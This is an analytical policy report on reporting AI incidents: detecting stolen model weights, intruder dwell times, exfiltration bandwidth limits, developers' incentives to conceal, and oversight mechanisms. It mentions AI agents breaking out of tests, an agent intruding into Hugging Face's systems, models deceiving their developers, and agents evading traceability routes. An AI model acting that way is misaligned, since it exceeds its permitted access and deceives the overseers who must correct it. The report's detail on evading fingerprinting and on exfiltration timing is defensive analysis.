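Once a developer has a suspicious file, it can compare the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from every bit of the contents, with the fingerprints of its own models. An accidental match is so unlikely that investigators can ignore the possibility. But changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, so a mismatch does not rule out theft. A thief who retrains the model to remove its refusals will change the fingerprint, even without meaning to avoid detection.

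Comparing the weights themselves is more robust. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if their developers used the same data. A retrained or compressed copy stays close to its original. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Their second test, for cases where someone has deliberately disguised the relationship, also worked well in their experiments, but it lacks the exact error rates of the first.

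A shared origin does not prove theft. Mensch said that Mistral had built the leaked model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had published. A comparison would have shown that the two models were closely related, although Mistral had stolen nothing from Meta. To prove theft, a developer has to match the file to a version that only it possessed.

Developers can mark their weights in advance to help identify stolen copies. If each partner receives a slightly different copy, the mark can reveal which partner's copy got out, though not who took it. Developers can also train the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, which investigators can ask even when they can reach the suspect model only through a website. Suppose a developer plants ten questions, each with a random four-digit answer. An unrelated model would guess any one answer correctly about once in 10,000 tries. If three answers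 survive retraining, the chance that an unrelated model would guess at least three correctly is about one in eight billion, provided that nobody has leaked the questions.

Without such a mark, similar answers are poor evidence that weights were stolen, because a distilled model can sound like the original without containing any of its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that Chinese companies were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*), so a developer that reported every similar model as weight theft would often be wrong.

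| Method | What investigators need | If someone has altered the copy | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | The suspect file | Fails after any change | The files are identical |
| Comparison of weights | The suspect file | Usually still works | The models share an origin |
| Mark in the weights | The suspect file | May weaken | The file came from a marked copy |
| Secret questions | Access to the running model | May weaken | The model very probably came from the marked one |
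| Comparison of ordinary answers | Access to the running model | Unreliable even without changes | The models behave alike |

All these methods compare a suspect model with the original, so they cannot detect a theft if the thief runs the model on private machines and shows it to nobody.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

There are no good statistics on the theft of model weights, so the nearest substitute is data on intruders in company networks generally. The best-known series comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder was inside a network before being detected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. It was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel.

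The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. These figures are more relevant to frontier weights because a spy tries to stay hidden, while a criminal who wants a ransom must eventually announce the break-in. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who establish themselves in routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which often lack standard monitoring.

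Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside body told them in another 34%, according to Fixed Intel, and most of the rest presumably heard from the attackers. The median dwell time was nine days for intrusions that companies detected themselves and 25 days for those they learned about from someone outside. Part of this gap may arise because the intrusions that companies miss are harder to find.

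Dwell time is an imperfect measure of how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed. It starts when the intruder gets in, before any weights are copied, so the delay after the theft would be shorter. However, the figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Frontier developers probably watch their networks more closely than the average victim, but they also attract more capable thieves.

If an intrusion went undetected for 122 days, New York would receive the report 125 days after the intruder got in and California after 137, even if both deadlines started at detection.

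Companies usually keep logs for 90 days, but some intruders stay in their systems for much longer. Kutscher reports that attackers using the BRICKSTORM malware remained hidden for nearly 400 days. A developer whose early logs had been deleted might learn that someone had been in its systems but not when they arrived or what they took first. It could then struggle to tell California even the date of the incident. Kutscher advises keeping logs far longer. For weights, this should take very little storage, since the logs only need to list everyone who opened a few files.

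### What developers say about their security

RAND's study sorts defences into five security levels by the attackers they can withstand. It identifies 38 ways attackers might get at weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company of one of the study's co-authors. The FAR.AI talk describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs, level 3 as aimed at criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 as what a developer needs when it is a state's priority target.

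On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3. The claim came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, goes further than Reuters' wording and puts both companies below a "required" level 3, but RAND's levels are recommendations, not legal requirements.

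The companies' replies make the report more believable. Anthropic accepts that it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. OpenAI says protecting its models is a main priority and that it has several layers of defence, which does not contradict a rating of level 3. According to one person cited in the Reuters investigation, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

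If the rating is about right, the attackers these companies are least able to stop also stay hidden longest. A reporting law would then work less well against foreign governments, which lawmakers worry about most, than against criminals and careless insiders.

The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND's companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), notes that a brief conversation can be enough to give away some algorithmic insights, which are the methods and know-how behind a model. Weights can run to a trillion numbers, too many to pass on that way.

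### Using the size of the file

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the connection speed gives the time needed to send the model. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts the file to a quarter of that size.

| Outgoing speed | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
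| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

At normal data-centre speeds, a thief finishes copying the weights before anyone reads the first alert. Faster reporting cannot prevent this, and detection would have to work within minutes. Limiting outbound transfers to 10 megabits a second makes the copying take more than two weeks. If the developer notices on day 5, the thief has 27% of the file, which is probably useless alone, and the developer can cut the connection, so the event becomes an attempted theft.

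Even under that limit, an intruder could copy the full weights within a typical stay. To make a full copy take longer than the median stay of 14 days, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to less than about 13 megabits a second. To make it take as long as the 122-day median for espionage, the limit would have to be about 1.5 megabits a second, or a quarter of that if the copy is compressed. Even then, half of intruders would stay long enough to finish.

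Strict limits on outgoing data are awkward for a company that sells answers, but text needs little capacity. A user reading an answer as the model writes it receives perhaps 200 bytes a second, so a 10-megabit connection could serve about 6,000 people at once. A popular service needs many such connections, and 100 of them add up to a gigabit a second, so the developer has to monitor the total as well as each connection. Images and video need far more capacity, and an approved transfer to a cloud host needs a separate, closely guarded route.

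Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. It called these controls preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. Network limits don't protect a copy on a researcher's laptop, so they work only if the developer first removes such copies.

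In the hypothetical theft used earlier to compare deadlines, the intruder started on day 0, the alert came on day 20, and the developer had a reasonable belief on day 23. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, the copy would have been complete on day 19, one day before the alert. With a limit of 5 megabits a second, it would have taken 37 days, and the intruder would have had about 62% of the file by day 23. New York would have received its report on day 26, after the developer had stopped the theft.

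## Whether a developer that knows will report

When a developer finds a stolen copy of its weights or an agent acting outside its limits, its own staff decide whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable event, usually before anyone outside the company knows about it. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to tell anyone that it considered an event and chose not to report it, so officials can review only the events that someone reports or that become public.

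A company can stay silent without lying or breaking the law. If a rule depends on whether an agent's actions were "significant" or whether risk "materially increased", the company can choose the narrower of two reasonable readings, and the people making that choice know how a report could hurt the company.

### What a report can cost

A candid report sets out which safeguards failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. As Hoefer points out, that information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. For example, OpenAI's concession that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response would interest anyone suing the company over the Hugging Face attack.

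Reports can also lead to investigations. In its October statement, the White House task force said it expected developers to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement and to compensate those harmed, according to RMF24. A few days after developers signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, the Federal Trade Commission prepared for legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, citing Bloomberg.

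Bad news is especially unwelcome to a company about to sell shares. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, the month it disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. But silence is also risky, because investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of its prospectus.

American developers do not need a permit to train a model, so they cannot lose one by reporting an incident. But the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to suspend a model, and the European Commission can already require a provider to withdraw one from the market. A developer may fear that an honest report would be the first evidence for such an order.

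Anthropic told the US government about the visa applications itself, although SB 53 did not require it to. In response, the task force publicly warned that it would not tolerate late notice. Other developers could conclude that they should report sooner, or that Anthropic would have received no warning if it had said nothing.

### Fines and the chance of exposure

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is always less than a day's revenue. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million.

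Whether a fine would change the developer's decision depends partly on how likely the incident is to come out anyway. Suppose the incident would cost the developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales once it became known, whoever revealed it. A developer that reports loses the $50 million for certain, while one that stays silent loses it only if the incident comes out anyway, with probability *p*. In that case it also loses an extra amount because of the concealment, for example through a fine and lost trust. Reporting is cheaper only if that extra amount is more than $50 million × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

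| Chance that the incident comes out anyway | Extra cost needed if disclosure costs $50 million | Extra cost needed if disclosure costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million | $90 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $5.6 million | $1.1 million |
| 99% | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |

If California's $1 million fine were the only extra cost of being caught, a developer facing $50 million in losses once an incident became public would save money by staying silent unless the chance of exposure was above 98%. With a European fine of $600 million, that threshold would fall to about 8%. Real companies also care about their reputation for honesty, and some of their staff would refuse to hide an incident regardless of the losses. But the two state fines are too small to give developers much reason to report by themselves. Legislators could achieve more by making exposure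 more likely or disclosure cheaper.

### Secrecy and protection from liability

Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for a developer. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain one through a records request. The exemption does not in itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own records in a lawsuit. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill goes further by limiting how the government could use a report against the company that filed it.

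GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection in return for early, candid reports. Deciding what the protection should cover is difficult. If it covered the incident itself, a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting it, and victims would lose their claims. A narrower version would bar agencies from using the report as evidence, or reduce the fine, but leave victims free to sue. It could also apply only to reports filed on time, which would give developers a reason to report quickly. A pilot makes sense because nobody yet knows how much protection it takes to change what companies disclose.

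Secrecy can also harm people outside the company. The Philadelphia police would not have learned from a confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services that a homicide tip they had received was false. The state can pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require it to warn a victim.

### The White House's change of approach

MeriTalk reports that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said on 12 October that developers must notify the government when problems arise, and pointed to existing product-liability law as one way to hold them accountable. A developer would take this to mean that it must hand over evidence that others might use against it.

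On 12 November the task force discussed legal relief, but accounts of the meeting disagree about who would receive it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which relies on an administration spokesperson's statement, describes options for letting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks and security flaws without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, and quotes it as saying that "the cybersecurity risk environment has changed".

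According to Shorouk, Bloomberg cited an unnamed official as saying that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report. Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* matches CNA's account, but it draws on Reuters' account of the same meeting, so it is not independent confirmation.

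The better-supported reading is that the task force wanted to protect organisations that suffer AI-driven attacks, not developers whose agents carry them out. The accounts are compatible if an AI company is the victim. A developer that lost its weights to an AI-driven attack might then qualify for relief, but OpenAI would not have qualified for what its agents did to Hugging Face.

Even a developer that qualified for the relief would get limited protection. The task force only encouraged agencies to hold back, and their restraint would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Twelve months is also short for a theft of weights, because the harm may appear after the protection ends.

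The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also gives legal protection to companies that share information about digital threats with one another and the government, but it was due to expire in December 2026, CNA reports. It was written for attacks on computer systems, so it would fit the theft of model weights better than an agent that went beyond its instructions.

### Employees and members of the public

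Employees may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

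These protections share the reporting rule's weakness. Suppose an engineer learns that an agent has entered another company's systems and that her employer has not reported it. If nobody was injured, the employer has probably not broken SB 53's reporting rule. She would have to rely on the danger to the public for protection, and one intrusion that did little damage may not be enough. Lowering the reporting threshold would therefore produce more reports and also protect more whistleblowers.

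The protections also leave out people who might notice a theft first. A network engineer whose job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents may not be covered, and the term "employee" does not clearly include an outside contractor.

Members of the public can also report to California, but the state office only has to review reports from developers and may choose whether to review the rest. That discretion is reasonable, since many people will mistake an odd answer from a chatbot for an emergency. But a report from a company whose servers an agent has entered deserves more attention, and the law gives it no priority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users and victims as well as companies among those who should report, though it leaves out whistleblowing and attacks by outsiders on the models themselves.

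### Whether to require near-miss reports

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Earlier proposals were often narrower. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legally mandated system and compares frontier AI development with aviation and civilian nuclear power, but it covers only incidents after a model is deployed. On a literal reading, it would have missed most of the 2026 incidents because the agents were being tested.

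The main argument for near-miss reports is that they can reveal recurring problems that a single accident may not. Aviation learned this from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake about six weeks earlier and had told their own airline, but the warning did not reach TWA. The confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began in 1976, partly in response.

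A near miss should also cost less to disclose, because there is no victim to sue the company. Disclosure might cost a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time instead of the $50 million in the calculation above.

A near miss inside a company is the easiest event to hide, because it leaves no trace outside the company. A legal duty to report it would be hard to enforce. Honest developers would file reports while others kept quiet, and the honest ones might then look more dangerous. Developers that run more tests also tend to find more near misses, so if officials or journalists ranked companies by the number of reports, developers would have a reason to test less. A vague definition of what must be reported would make this worse. Slides from NIST's May 2026 workshop advise governments to define incident reporting precisely and to avoid deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

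Aviation uses two reporting systems. Aircraft operators in the United States must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots can voluntarily report other close calls to NASA. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes are excluded. The waiver protects the person who made the mistake, whereas the proposals for AI mostly protect the company and do little for an engineer who fears her manager will blame her.

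Dixon and Frase (2024) drew a similar lesson from reporting systems in other fields. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Their follow-up on a mandatory regime, published by CSET in January 2025, set out what each report should document so that officials could compare incidents.

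Under the aviation model, a mandatory list would cover loss-of-control events that staff can recognise without much debate, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that should be offline. Other near misses could go to a voluntary system with legal protection. The October guidance could become the voluntary part, because the NSA (2026) presents its practices as advice and neither the NSA nor NIST regulates AI developers. The mandatory list could also include any unexplained transfer large enough to hold a usable copy of the weights.

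### Checks that do not depend on the developer

AI companies disclosed several of the year's breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA. Such discoveries make it riskier to stay silent, because a company that expects to be found out has less to gain from waiting. But researchers and victims may not know whose agent it is, so GovAI wants rules that make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. One way would be to send all traffic from a developer's test machines through registered internet addresses, which a victim could look up. An agent that found another route out would defeat the scheme, though the attempt would be good evidence of a breakout.

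Competitors may hear of a problem before a government does. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers threats that involve unauthorised access to frontier models, which could include the theft of weights, but it was unclear how the agreement was used. The Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting. According to the NIST workshop slides, such exchanges should not accidentally trigger reporting duties, since companies might stop talking to each other. But without such a trigger, several developers could know about a theft without the authorities knowing.

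The accord that developers signed with President Trump endorsed independent auditors, who can look inside a company. Kupor suggested that these auditors report to the company's board, while officials keep the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk. An auditor would be most useful here for reviewing decisions that nobody else sees. It could sample alerts that staff closed and events that lawyers judged not reportable, and check whether an outsider would agree. This would work only if the developer had to keep those records and the auditor could tell the government about a serious disagreement. Reporting only to the board would not be enough, because its members share the company's reasons for staying silent.

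An evaluator who works inside the company can learn of an incident while it is happening. METR's investigation at OpenAI's offices came close to this, but it took place after the event and at OpenAI's invitation. GovAI says the year's voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. It wants independent investigations to be compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses; the EU's rules do not require them. GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, because otherwise a developer might delete the relevant logs before investigators arrive.

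Government testing is better at finding what a model can do than what it has already done. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a presidential order of June 2026 provides for government access to AI models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version set the limit at 90 days, but Trump had declined to sign it less than two weeks before because he feared it would stifle innovation. Participation is voluntary. Testers might provoke an agent into misbehaving and then ask whether the developer had seen the same thing. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so testers whose access depended on a release date would not have seen it.

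### Reports that are secret, thin or late

A regulator can use a confidential report without publishing it. It can ask an intelligence agency whether anyone is offering the stolen weights for sale, or warn power companies about a type of attack without naming the developer. More specific warnings are harder to keep anonymous, because people who know the industry may guess the source. A victim may also need the developer's name so that the two can compare records, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did.

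If a report gives little detail, what officials learn depends largely on whether they can ask further questions. California's statute gives its office no explicit power to demand records or send investigators after a report arrives, so the office would largely depend on the developer's cooperation. The state's Attorney General could investigate a suspected violation, but a short report that contains the four required items is not a violation. New York's office can require more information by regulation. The developer may also have published its own account of the incident, but that can lack detail too. For example, Anthropic's report on its models' actions did not name the systems involved, according to UA.News.

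A late report can still help officials find other victims and prevent a repeat. It is less useful for stopping an agent or working out what a thief took, particularly if other companies' logs have expired. Officials could at least require the developer to explain the delay. GovAI also proposes that developers write plans to fix the failures behind an incident, and that someone check that they carry them out. Those plans would be useful however late the report was, but all of this takes people to do the work. The NIST slides warn governments not to assume that a reporting mandate can substitute for the capacity to respond.

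### California's first annual summary

California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from January 2027. These summaries may provide the first public evidence of how developers use their discretion, but the Office must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The summary could show how many incidents developers reported and, if the office chooses to break the figures down, how many involved internal use. The count of incidents in which a model deceived its developer would be the most informative, because only that category requires no harm. Even one such report would show that a company had accepted that its model's behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. It might also defeat the anonymity, since readers would immediately think of Hugging Face.

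A count of zero would prove little. Because of the injury condition, every developer could have complied fully and had nothing to report, but the count would also be zero if companies had missed incidents or read the definition narrowly. The summary also cannot show how long incidents went unnoticed, because the reports do not have to include a discovery date. If OpenAI voluntarily told the state about the Hugging Face break-in, the summary might leave it out, because officials do not consider it a critical safety incident.

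The Attorney General must publish a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports, also starting in January 2027. If that summary described many employee warnings while the incident summary listed no incidents, legislators would have reason to ask what those employees had seen that their companies did not report.
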